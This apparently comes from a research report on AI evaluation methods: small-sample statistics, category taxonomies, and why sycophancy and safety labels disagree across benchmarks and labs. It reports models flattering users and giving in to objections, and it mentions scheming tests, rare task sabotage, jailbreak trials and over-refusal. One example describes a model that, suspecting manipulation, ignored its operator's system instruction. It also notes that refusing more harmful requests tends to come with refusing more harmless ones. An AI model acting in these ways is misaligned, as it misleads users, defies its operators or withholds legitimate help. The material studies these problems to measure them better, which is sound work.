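| Recognising emotions | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Understanding sarcasm | 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% |
| Tracking false beliefs | 9 of 12 | 75% | 47% to 91% |
| Noticing social blunders | 2 of 8 | 25% | 7% to 59% |
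| All social cognition | 239 of 280 | 85% | 81% to 89% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors". For a score *p* on *n* items, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

A model that gets 9 of 12 questions right might be able to answer barely more than half of such questions, or nearly all of them. With 900 of 1,200 right, the score is still 75%, but the interval is only 72% to 77%. Even eight items can reveal a severe weakness, though, as with social blunders, where the whole interval lies below the model's overall score.

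Measuring rare behaviours takes far more data. If a model sabotages its task in a fraction *r* of trials, the chance of seeing no sabotage in 300 independent trials is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *r* is 1%, so seeing no sabotage in 300 trials is still compatible with a rate of about 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million conversations. Seeing none in 12 trials is compatible with a rate of 22%. These figures assume that the trials are independent, and thirty rewordings of each of ten scenarios provide less evidence than 300 different scenarios.

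### Counting a test under every broader category

The simplest solution is hierarchical roll-up, which counts each item under its own category and every category above it. The 12 false-belief items then also count toward the 85% for social cognition. An item that tests both sarcasm and emotions should count once in each subcategory but only once in the broad total.

Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o name each skill at several levels of detail, so that items testing a narrow skill could also be counted under broader ones. An item that required "treble clef recognition" also got the labels "symbol identification", "visual recognition" and "perception". They also combined 12 benchmarks, which gave them 51% more skills with enough items than analysing each benchmark separately.

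A roll-up gives a precise score for a broader category, which can mislead people. In the table, 71% of the items are about emotions, so the broad score of 85% mostly measures how well the model recognises emotions. Someone who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect a problem with social blunders. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of items in each subcategory next to the broad score.

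### Partial pooling

A middle course is to move each small category's score part of the way towards the average of related categories. Statisticians call this partial pooling. One simple version is

estimate = (right answers + *m* × *μ*) ÷ (items + *m*)

where *μ* is the typical score for related categories and *m* is how many items' worth of evidence that average counts for. With *μ* = 80% and *m* = 20, the estimate for false beliefs is (9 + 16) ÷ (12 + 20) = 78%.

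| Subcategory | Own score | Estimate, *m* = 20 | Estimate, *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising emotions | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Understanding sarcasm | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tracking false beliefs | 75% | 78% | 76% |
| Noticing social blunders | 25% | 64% | 46% |

Estimates for large categories hardly change. With *m* = 20, the interval for false beliefs narrows from 47%–91% to about 63%–90%, as if the company had tested more items. But this extra precision comes from assuming that the four skills are alike. If the model is bad at noticing social blunders, the 64% estimate is badly wrong. That estimate also lies outside the interval calculated from the eight items alone.

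In practice, a statistical model estimates *m* from the data. If categories differ by more than chance would explain, the estimate is small and the model adjusts their scores only slightly. The model can estimate *m* well from several dozen categories but not from four, which is an advantage of a detailed taxonomy.

*SkillEval* (2026) describes a related method that extracts skills shared by many problems, then trains a neural network to estimate a model's ability on each skill from its answers. The network predicted individual answers with an AUC of 0.82, and its predicted benchmark scores correlated with the real ones at 0.989. Because common skills largely determine a benchmark's score, the high correlation is only weak evidence that the method estimates rare skills well.

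### How NeuroQuery handles rare terms

NeuroQuery predicts a brain map from a text, and it uses common terms to help with rare ones. The coordinates in an article contain so little information that it can take hundreds of articles to find a pattern for one term. Words are more consistent. A few articles about aphasia, the loss of language, are enough to show that the term is related to "language". The program therefore learns which words are related separately from which words predict brain activity:

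1. It records how often each of 13,459 articles uses each of 7,547 terms, giving less weight to terms that nearly all articles use.
2. It fits a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict reported activity at about 28,000 points in the brain from these terms.
3. It adds up the squared coefficients of each term across the brain, after adjusting them for uncertainty. It keeps only terms whose total is more than two standard deviations above the average, which leaves about 200, and fits the regression again with those.
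4. It describes the articles as mixtures of 300 topics, and treats two terms as related if they are prominent in the same topics.
5. Given a query, it moves 10% of each term's weight to related terms, drops any term that isn't among the 200, and adds up the brain maps of the rest.

As a formula,

predicted map = *B* *P* *S*ᵀ *q*, where *S* = 0.9 *I* + 0.1 *T*

Here *q* holds the weights of the query's terms, *T* holds how related each term is to every other term, and *I* leaves terms unchanged. *P* selects the 200 terms, and *B* holds their brain maps.

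Suppose someone enters "prosopagnosia", the inability to recognise faces, and the term isn't among the 200. Say 50% of its relatedness is to "face", 30% to "fusiform" (a brain region) and 20% to terms without maps. After smoothing, the weights are 0.9 for "prosopagnosia", 0.05 for "face", 0.03 for "fusiform" and 0.02 for the terms without maps. The program drops "prosopagnosia" and the terms without maps, so the prediction is five parts "face" map to three parts "fusiform" map. The low total weight doesn't matter because the program rescales the result.

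To test this, NeuroQuery's designers took common terms such as "language" and deleted them from more and more articles. For many terms, the program needed only about a dozen articles to produce a map close to the original, whereas Neurosynth typically needed hundreds. For each of 1,000 pairs of terms, they also removed every article that mentioned both terms and predicted the map for the combination. The median correlation between the predicted map and the map from the removed articles was 0.85.

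The first test probably overstates how well the method works, because "language" still has well-studied neighbours after it is deleted from most articles, while a term that is rare to begin with may have none. The program's map for "ADHD" mostly highlights the cerebellum, because none of the terms closest to it has a reliable map. The map for "agnosia", an inability to recognise things, focuses on the visual system, because researchers have mostly studied visual agnosia. The website warns users about the failure with "ADHD", and they can spot the one with "agnosia" by checking which terms contributed to the map.

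A newer system, described in *NeuroConText* (Ghayem, Meudec and colleagues, 2026), replaces the word counts with a language model's representation of the full text. Given an unfamiliar article, it ranked the right brain map in its top ten out of about 1,000 in 22.6% of cases, compared with 7% for NeuroQuery, but it was only about as good as NeuroQuery at predicting the map itself. On short descriptions from NeuroVault, its maps overlapped less with the real ones than NeuroQuery's did (15% against 23%, by a common measure of overlap). Having GPT-4o expand the descriptions into article-like texts raised its score to 21%. Category names are also short, so NeuroQuery may still suit them better.

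AI evaluators could use a model's scores on related skills to predict its score on a skill with hardly any tests. They should treat the prediction as a hypothesis to test, which is how NeuroQuery's brain maps are meant to be used. A low predicted score is a reason to write tests for that skill first, but evaluators shouldn't take a high one as evidence that the model has the skill.

### Averages that don't ignore rare categories

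When evaluators average over items, common categories dominate the result. Menuet and colleagues avoided this with a measure they call weighted recall. For each label, they calculated how often the decoder ranked it among its first *k* guesses for maps that really had that label, and then averaged over the labels:

weighted recall at *k* = (1 ÷ number of labels) × Σ (maps with the label where it ranks in the top *k* ÷ maps with the label)

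A decoder therefore can't score well just by recognising vision and hearing. The 66% reported for the first ten guesses is an average of this kind.

Applying the same idea to the invented company's results gives (90 + 80 + 75 + 25) ÷ 4 = 67.5% for social cognition, instead of 85%. This makes the weakness visible but the average less reliable, because each item about social blunders counts 25 times as much as an item about emotions. One more right answer on social blunders would raise the score by about 3 points, compared with 0.4 points for the ordinary average. The margin of error grows from about 4 points to about 10.

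The average over categories also depends on how finely someone divided them. Evaluators should report both averages, because a large gap between them is a sign that the model does worse in the small categories.

### Finding categories automatically

The categories discussed so far were given in advance, but researchers can also have a language model propose them from the test items, and then look for groups on which a model does badly. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced its categories in four steps. First, a language model described the ability that each item requires. A second program then turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists. Next, a clustering method used these lists to divide the items into groups, and kept dividing the groups until each held a single item. Finally, the language model named each group by summarising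 the smaller groups within it.

The resulting tree contains categories of every size, so the method includes a rule for choosing which to report. The user sets a threshold, such as 75% correct. Starting from the top, the program uses a binomial test to check whether a model's score in a category is significantly below the threshold. It reports the category as a weakness only if every subcategory with enough items is also significantly below it. If a model fails at algebra overall but does well at basic operations, the program goes on to check the subcategories and may report only abstract algebra. It stops when a category has too few items.

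Under this test, a small category must score much lower than a large one to count as weak. At the usual 5% significance level and a threshold of 75%, a category with 12 items counts as weak only if the model gets at most 5 right (42%). With 1,200 items, about 875 right (73%) is low enough. The program will therefore miss moderate weaknesses in small categories.

Zeng and colleagues compared EvalTree with two earlier methods. One asks a language model how failed items differ from solved ones, and the other sorts items into a single-level list of abilities. They ran three tests:

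- They found weaknesses with one part of a benchmark and checked them on another part. For mathematics problems and real user requests, models scored lower on EvalTree's weaknesses than on those from the other methods.
- They planted ten weaknesses in made-up results, so that they knew the right answer. EvalTree generally recovered these better than the other methods did at their best.
- They generated training data aimed at the weaknesses of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its accuracy in mathematics improved 2.5 times as much as with the same amount of general mathematics data.

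The other two methods also cost about 20 and 8 times as much as EvalTree in language-model use to find 20 weaknesses on the mathematics benchmark.

The third test is the most convincing because it shows that the categories are useful for something besides describing the data. But the significance tests are less reliable than they look, because Zeng and colleagues didn't correct for running many of them. If 100 categories were exactly at the threshold, about five would fail by chance. The researchers suggest allowing for this when setting the threshold.

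Apparent weaknesses can also come from the benchmark. In Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, EvalTree found a category of sensitive conversations in which weak older models ranked well above GPT-4. Many of the requests were toxic, and voters preferred models that complied. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of a newly defined failure, in which a model notices part of a problem and then drops it. This seemed to be the dominant failure for all 12 models and in all 11 languages, but checks with native speakers traced the result to a defect in the benchmark. Someone should read a sample of the items before adding a newly discovered category to a taxonomy.

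EvalTree's successors aim for more specific categories. *COMPREHEND* (Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that EvalTree's category names are too vague and its tree is lopsided. Its method pairs the most similar requests, has a language model describe what both requests in each pair ask for, and repeats this with the descriptions until only one is left. On 256 real user requests, the descriptions kept about twice as much of the important information as EvalTree's did. Reports that a language model wrote from the new tree better predicted Llama-2 7B's scores on individual requests (a correlation of 0.45 instead of 0.36), but were hardly better for Gemma 7B (0.20 instead of 0.19).

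Better descriptions don't solve the shortage of data. Pairing 256 requests in this way produces 255 categories, of which 128 start with two requests each and only seven contain 64 or more. A score based on two requests is nearly worthless, although the narrow categories can still help a developer understand a particular failure.

### When to add, split or merge categories

A taxonomy needs an "other" category that someone reviews regularly. If 40 of 500 failures end up there and 15 of them are alike, those 15 should probably have their own category. Without "other", people have to force unfamiliar cases into existing categories, and nobody notices that a category is missing.

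Several recent projects have rules that limit the growth of such lists. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a language model may add a category of reasoning error only when an error fits none of the existing ones, and it consolidates the list afterwards. This produced 8 categories with 56 subcategories, including one for "other" failures of self-monitoring. The instructions in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) set a maximum number of categories and forbid overlap. Overlap is hard to avoid, however. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, half of all failures belonged to more than one category.

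Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, also check whether others can apply the categories. Their system, AdaMAST, builds a list of failure categories from records of an AI agent's actions. Four language models then label new records independently. The system accepts the list once their average agreement (kappa) reaches 0.75 and the categories cover at least 70% of what they are meant to cover. Otherwise, it merges overlapping categories, adds ones for failures that nothing covers, and rewrites unclear ones, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues note that labelers can agree and still be wrong, so they also compared AdaMAST's labels with those of human experts on a separate set of records. Kappa was 0.68, compared with 0.52 for a list written by hand.

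Another check is to repeat the discovery with a different language model. *GRACE* (2026) did this for eight categories of reasoning error and found that the two models used the same categories but at different rates. On one part of the test, for example, "groundedness violation" accounted for 39.5% of one model's critiques and 42.5% of the other's.

A reasonable rule is to split a category only if both parts would have enough items to show a difference. If a model scores 80% on one half of a 400-item category and 60% on the other, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the split is informative. With 12 items in each half, the margin would be about 36 points, more than the gap itself. Categories should be merged when they are two names for the same thing, as with the 27 pairs of synonyms that Menuet and colleagues merged, but two different abilities shouldn't be merged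 just because both have few tests.

Lists of failure categories made for one system may not suit another. AdaMAST's lists for six domains overlapped by an average of 0.14, measured as the categories in both lists divided by the categories in either. Two lists of 20 with 5 in common would have about this overlap. When Cemri and colleagues mapped the categories onto broader families of failure, the overlap rose to 0.50. Evaluators could compare systems using the broad families and keep the narrow categories for fixing each system.

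### Does a long tail just make a taxonomy look complete?

A sceptic could object that a list as long as Fang and colleagues' 91 subskills would look thorough even if most of the subskills had hardly any tests. A company could publish the list and give the impression that it had checked everything on it. Roll-up and partial pooling could make this worse, because they produce a number for every category, including those with almost no data.

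An empty category is worth keeping if it's clearly marked as empty, because readers can then see what nobody has tested. Deleting it would make coverage look better without adding any tests. Evaluators should also mark any estimate for a category that relies on results from other categories, and state how many categories have enough test items of their own.

For abilities, it is feasible to add enough tests to the categories that have few. About 100 items are enough to estimate a score to within 10 points, so 91 subskills would need about 9,000 items, fewer than the 16,108 in ADeLe. Language models can help write them. Moayeri and colleagues generated questions aimed at particular skills, and models' results on these questions agreed with their results on existing items for the same skills.

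The objection is stronger for rare behaviours. An evaluator needs about 30,000 independent trials without an occurrence to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, and covering 91 kinds of situation separately would take about 2.7 million. Roll-up only helps estimate the average rate. If a model behaves well in 300 trials of each kind, its average rate of misbehaviour across all of them is probably below 1 in 9,000, but its rate in any one kind could still be as high as 1 in 100.

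## Where do labels fail to transfer between AI laboratories?

Labels fail to transfer mostly when evaluators test how AI models behave, such as whether they flatter users, and less often when they test what models can do. There are four separate causes:

- Evaluators use one name for different behaviours.
- They use different names for one behaviour.
- They run the same test under different conditions.
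- They judge the same answers differently.

A shared taxonomy can give laboratories common names for their tests, but scores can still differ if the laboratories use different test conditions or graders.

### How much does a shared label tell us?

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their designers said the tests measured. If the labels are sound, two benchmarks with the same label should rank the models more similarly than two with different labels.

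Eight benchmarks were excluded because their scores were too close together or depended too much on answer format. Among the other 48, scores on benchmarks with the same capability label agreed with each other. But scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with scores on knowledge benchmarks as with those on other reasoning benchmarks, so the distinction between those two labels added little information.

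The safety labels had the opposite problem. Two benchmarks meant to measure bias, or two meant to measure refusal of harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero, so a model's rank on one "bias" benchmark could be almost useless for predicting its rank on another. The low correlations don't show which benchmarks are bad, and Desai and colleagues think some safety concepts may have several independent parts.

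The design of a bias test also mattered, more than its subject did. The gender and race versions of the same benchmark agreed better than two different benchmarks on gender did. If "gender bias" and "racial bias" were separate parts, we would expect the opposite.

### One name for different behaviours

Sycophancy is the best-documented case. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), a study from Anthropic, describes it as matching a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. Cheng, Yu and colleagues, who built the ELEPHANT benchmark, define it as excessively preserving a user's desired self-image, which a model can do without stating anything false.

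In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models. They conclude that OpenAI mainly treats sycophancy as a failure to be an accurate source of information, while Anthropic treats it as a character flaw in someone the user trusts. They also found that neither company clearly addresses subtler forms, such as leaving out counterarguments.

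The tests reflect these differences. The table covers an early test by Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, SycEval by Fanous and colleagues, ELEPHANT, and the four-part benchmark *Syco-bench*.

| Test | What the model sees | Comparison condition | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | a user's background and beliefs, then a question with two options | none | choosing the option that fits the user's beliefs |
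| SycEval | a maths or medical question, then a user's objection | the model's answer without the objection | changing the answer after the objection |
| ELEPHANT | requests for advice and accounts of personal conflicts | people's answers, or an online community's verdict | validating the user, avoiding direct guidance, accepting the user's premise or excusing bad conduct |
| Syco-bench | arguments, opinions, ideas and delusional statements | in most parts, another person or another opinion in place of the user's | favouring the user's side, opinion or idea, or playing along with a delusion |

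The test by Perez and colleagues has no comparison condition. A model that agrees with a liberal user may be sycophantic or may just give liberal answers to everyone. If the users' views were evenly split, a model that ignored those views would still score about 50%.

These tests can give opposite results on the same question. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on small open models at several stages of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The SycEval figures include only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

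| Model | SycEval | Perez and colleagues | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 → 42.6 | 71.4 → 91.7 | 41.2 → 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 → 67.9 | 71.6 → 93.5 | 52.9 → 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 → 45.7 | 72.1 → 93.5 | 47.5 → 74.0 |

This training made every model less sycophantic on SycEval but more sycophantic on the other two tests. The scores from before the training are less reliable, because raw text predictors can't hold a proper conversation and Yang and colleagues had to discard incoherent answers. But the tests also give conflicting results for later stages. Between its first round of assistant training and its final version, Tülu 3 became 5.2 points less sycophantic on SycEval and 8.7 points more sycophantic on the test by Perez and colleagues.

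In a survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy. But Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, and that most of the final level was present before that training. Whether preference training is the main cause in a particular model still depends on which test one uses, so the choice of test matters for deciding what to fix.

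Rankings of companies disagree as well. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. Different versions of Gemini or different sets of rivals could explain part of this disagreement. Syco-bench avoids that problem by giving all four of its tests to the same models, and it still found only weak correlations between their scores. *PARROT* (2025) puts the correlations below 0.3, so one test explains less than 9% of the variation in another. Syco-bench acknowledges that either the tests measure separate aspects of sycophancy or some of them measure something else.

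In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that agreement with a user and praise of a user correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity. They could strengthen or weaken either without affecting the other. So a developer who trained a model to stop agreeing with false claims would have little reason to expect it to flatter users less.

Ye and colleagues propose splitting the label by whether a model responds to the user's *position* (a claim or opinion) or to the user as a *person* (abilities or feelings), and by whether the behaviour is explicit or implicit. Of the 70 papers they reviewed, 44 covered explicit agreement with checkable claims. Only one covered implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

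They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (the opposite of sycophantic) to +3. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, and deferential language averaged 0.21. On a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, and the reliability of the average across all 106 experts was 0.96. A large panel could therefore produce a stable definition, but many of its members would disagree with it.

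SycEval and a survey by Ye and colleagues disagree about whether a change from a wrong answer to a right one is sycophancy. SycEval calls it "progressive" sycophancy, and calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" sycophancy. The survey classes the progressive kind as *non*-sycophantic. The disagreement is especially important for anyone who quotes SycEval's overall rate of about 58%, because that rate consists mostly of progressive changes, according to *PARROT*.

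"Deception" is also ambiguous. Early writers on AI safety often used it to mean a model strategically misleading people. Ye and colleagues cite a newer taxonomy that counts sycophancy as deception because it can leave users with false beliefs, whatever its cause. AIR 2024, a taxonomy of AI risks, uses "deception" for acts such as fraud and academic dishonesty, in which a person uses AI to deceive someone else. "Autonomy" has two meanings as well. SB 1119, a 2026 California bill, defines excessive sycophancy partly by whether it impairs the *user's* autonomy, whereas AI evaluators usually mean a model's ability to work without supervision.

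### Different names for one behaviour

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) report that the two researchers behind one study changed its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between August and October 2024. Someone who searched for only one term could miss the study. Another group asked models "are you sure?" and called the result the "FlipFlop experiment". Batzner and colleagues also note that nothing clearly separates this kind of test from an ordinary robustness test, which checks whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes slightly.

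Large companies use different names as well. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for four things:

- following instructions from the right source when instructions conflict
- resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards)
- hallucination
- scheming

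Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse among Anthropic's tests. OpenAI wrote that the misuse tests broadly matched its own work on "disallowed content", such as hate speech and illicit advice. A crosswalk would need to link these two names, and someone would have to read the tests to find out how closely they match.

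A test's name can also suggest that it measures safety when it mostly measures a capability. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that one can't tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they launch a model, so what they present as less bias may be better reasoning.

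Two lists of hazards are meant to give everyone the same names for them. The first version of AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, had 12 categories, including hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. AIR 2024 has 314 categories in four levels, drawn from eight government policies and 16 company policies.

| | AILuminate, first version | AIR 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 12 | 314, in four levels |
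| Purpose | to grade a system's answers to hazardous prompts | to give companies and regulators a common list of risks |
| Best suited to | comparing scores on one standard test | finding which policies and tests cover a risk |

One category in AILuminate can correspond to many in AIR 2024, so an evaluator can convert results only from AIR 2024, the more detailed list, to AILuminate. Such lists also describe harmful content better than they describe patterns of behaviour. For example, AILuminate's 12 categories do not include sycophancy.

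### The same test under different conditions

Small changes to a prompt can reverse a result. SycEval tested whether models give in more when a user objects before or after the model answers. On maths questions, sycophancy was 61.75% with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, a difference SycEval attributed to timing.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that early and late objections can also differ in whether they name an answer. An early objection has to name one, because the model hasn't yet given an answer to object to, but the two mildest late objections say only that the model is wrong. The paper adds the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, and tests three small models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a model ended up with the user's answer.

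| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free response | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, free response | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

The original comparison adds the two effects together. For Qwen2.5 3B, the sum is 45.7 − 14.3 = +31.4 points, which makes early objections look much more persuasive, although they are less persuasive when naming is held constant. This is again the psychologists' problem of pure insertion, because the experimenters changed two things when they meant to change one.

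Part of the naming effect may be mechanical, because a model that gives up its answer when no other is named can switch to a third. That can't explain the reversal in timing, because both conditions in that comparison name an answer. SycEval tested larger commercial models, and the effects may have been a different size in those models.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, this raised the rate at which Qwen2.5 3B gave in by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3 4B's rate by 7.8 points. The sample was small, and the wording of the instruction also changed slightly. With free responses and identical wording, the move lowered the rate by 5.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and had no effect on Qwen3 4B. Two laboratories that put the instruction in different places could therefore disagree about which model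 gives in more.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose a model gives in on 20% of attempts at a question. A laboratory that checks only the model's most likely answer would report 0%. One that averages over many attempts would report 20%. One that counts a failure if the model gives in at least once in ten independent attempts would report 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. All three could call their result the model's sycophancy rate on that question.

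A test can change while keeping its name. When Yang and colleagues ran SycEval, they replaced its maths questions with a sample from GSM8K and had GPT-5.5 write the objections. This was fine for comparing stages of training within their study, but their percentages are not comparable with the original ones.

Capability tests have this problem too. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models with those from HELM, a large benchmark project, on 14 benchmarks that both had run. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them and only 0.25 on the other four. Unlike Desai and colleagues, HELM had included worked examples in its prompts, which probably helped models answer in the required format. The comparison is rough because, with three models and no ties, a rank correlation on any one benchmark can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

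OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons in its exercise with Anthropic. In one test, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did very well, but probably in part because the attacks were tailored to another company's models. In the scheming tests, Claude Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning mode on than with it off, so a scheming rate for Opus 4 is incomplete without that setting.

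Some broad findings did transfer. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. OpenAI wrote that more standardised software for running tests would make future exercises easier, and that independent evaluators such as the US and UK government AI institutes could help with this.

### The same answers, judged differently

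Grading errors can distort comparisons between models. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways and used an automatic grader to score the answers. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors.

In one example, a landlord who despises babies, old people and people with disabilities asks what to tell them instead of the truth. Sonnet 4 refused bluntly, and the grader marked this as a success. Opus 4 told the landlord to apply lawful criteria, such as credit history, equally to everyone. The grader marked this as a failure, though the answer gave no help with discrimination. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude, because Claude more often redirected requests instead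 of flatly refusing them.

Random grading errors would be less harmful. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about models' long-term memory, compares an automatic sycophancy grader with human labels on 50 responses. The published figures imply that the grader and the human labels disagreed on 11 responses, but people marked 31 as failures and the grader marked 30, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. The errors in OpenAI's test didn't cancel out because they fell more heavily on one company's models.

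Graders also affect which benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks ranked models more similarly if both used a language model as the grader, and that sharing this kind of grader predicted agreement better than sharing a label did. The grader may not be the only reason, since these benchmarks also ask for free responses, while most of the others have fixed answers.

Sometimes evaluators agree about every single answer and still disagree about the score. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more false statements. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

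| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 70 | 10 |
| Right answers | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions answered | 50% | 33% |

The cautious model hallucinates less by one measure and more by the other. Both measures are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether users prefer no answer to a doubtful one.

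For sycophancy, the hardest judgement is when a change of mind is justified. *BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's objection can be real evidence, so a model that changes its answer may simply be updating its beliefs rationally. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 60% confident in A. A user who is right about such questions 70% of the time says B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A falls to

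(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 39%

The model should now switch from A to B. If A was correct, SycEval would count the switch as regressive sycophancy. *BASIL* therefore looks for changes beyond what the evidence justifies, but this requires evaluators to agree on how strongly a user's statement counts as evidence.

They could also ask people whether the responses seem sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues complained that none of the studies they reviewed had measured this. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues have since developed such a measure in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). According to Ye and colleagues, it has three components: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

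Shared software can make conditions and grading more uniform. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) present an Anthropic tool that takes a researcher's description of a behaviour, generates situations that might bring it out, and scores how often and how severely it occurs. They report that its scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels. But two laboratories that enter different descriptions of "sycophancy" will still get different tests.

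### What benchmark designers could do

Bean and colleagues looked for these weaknesses in published benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522, and 29 experts read the papers and kept 445.

As the first section reported, about three-quarters of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of "alignment" benchmarks, since they measure things like "harmlessness". In 61.2% of cases the designers described what they were measuring as a composite, which is one way that tests with the same name can measure different things. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities or behaviours, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates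 or statistical tests to compare models.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures, and score its parts separately.
2. Control for anything else that affects the score, such as difficulty with the answer format.
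3. Choose items that represent the whole task, not just those that are easy to get.
4. If items come from an older dataset, explain its limitations and compare results with the original.
5. Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
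8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure, and how it differs from existing ones.

Designers who followed this advice would have caught several of the problems above. An error analysis would reveal a grader that marks down polite refusals, and controlling for other influences would separate an objection's timing from its content. The advice helps less when laboratories use different names for the same thing, because a designer can define "agreeableness bias" perfectly and still not use the word that others search for. The review also covers only benchmarks published at conferences, so it leaves out companies' internal tests, such as most of those in the exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic.

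### Why propensities are harder to index than capabilities

A capability is what a model is able to do, while a propensity is what it tends to do. A model that solves a hard problem once, without help or luck, has shown the capability to solve it. A single response can't establish a propensity, because a propensity is a rate that depends on the situation.

Ye and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. If the rate was 8% for all other topics, the same model would be sycophantic in about 17% of conversations on a companionship service where half are about relationships. Claude's sycophancy rate therefore depends on the mix of topics, and an index that stored only one rate would mislead people who use the model for a different mix.

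The rate also depends on what the model takes the situation to be. In one of OpenAI's tests, the system message told Claude Sonnet 4 to answer anything but the right password with a fixed joke. A user then tried to trick the model into ignoring this instruction. Sonnet 4 wrote in its reasoning that the set-up might be role-play or attempted manipulation. It ignored the trick, but also ignored the original instruction and introduced itself as Claude. It might have followed the instruction if it had believed that a real company wrote it. The right way to treat a suspicious request may depend on whether the request is real, whereas a sum has the same answer in a test as anywhere else.

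A stronger propensity isn't always better or worse. A model that never changes its answer has no regressive sycophancy, but it also ignores users who correct its mistakes. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off for refusal, where models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. An index would need both rates to distinguish a careful model from one that refuses everything.

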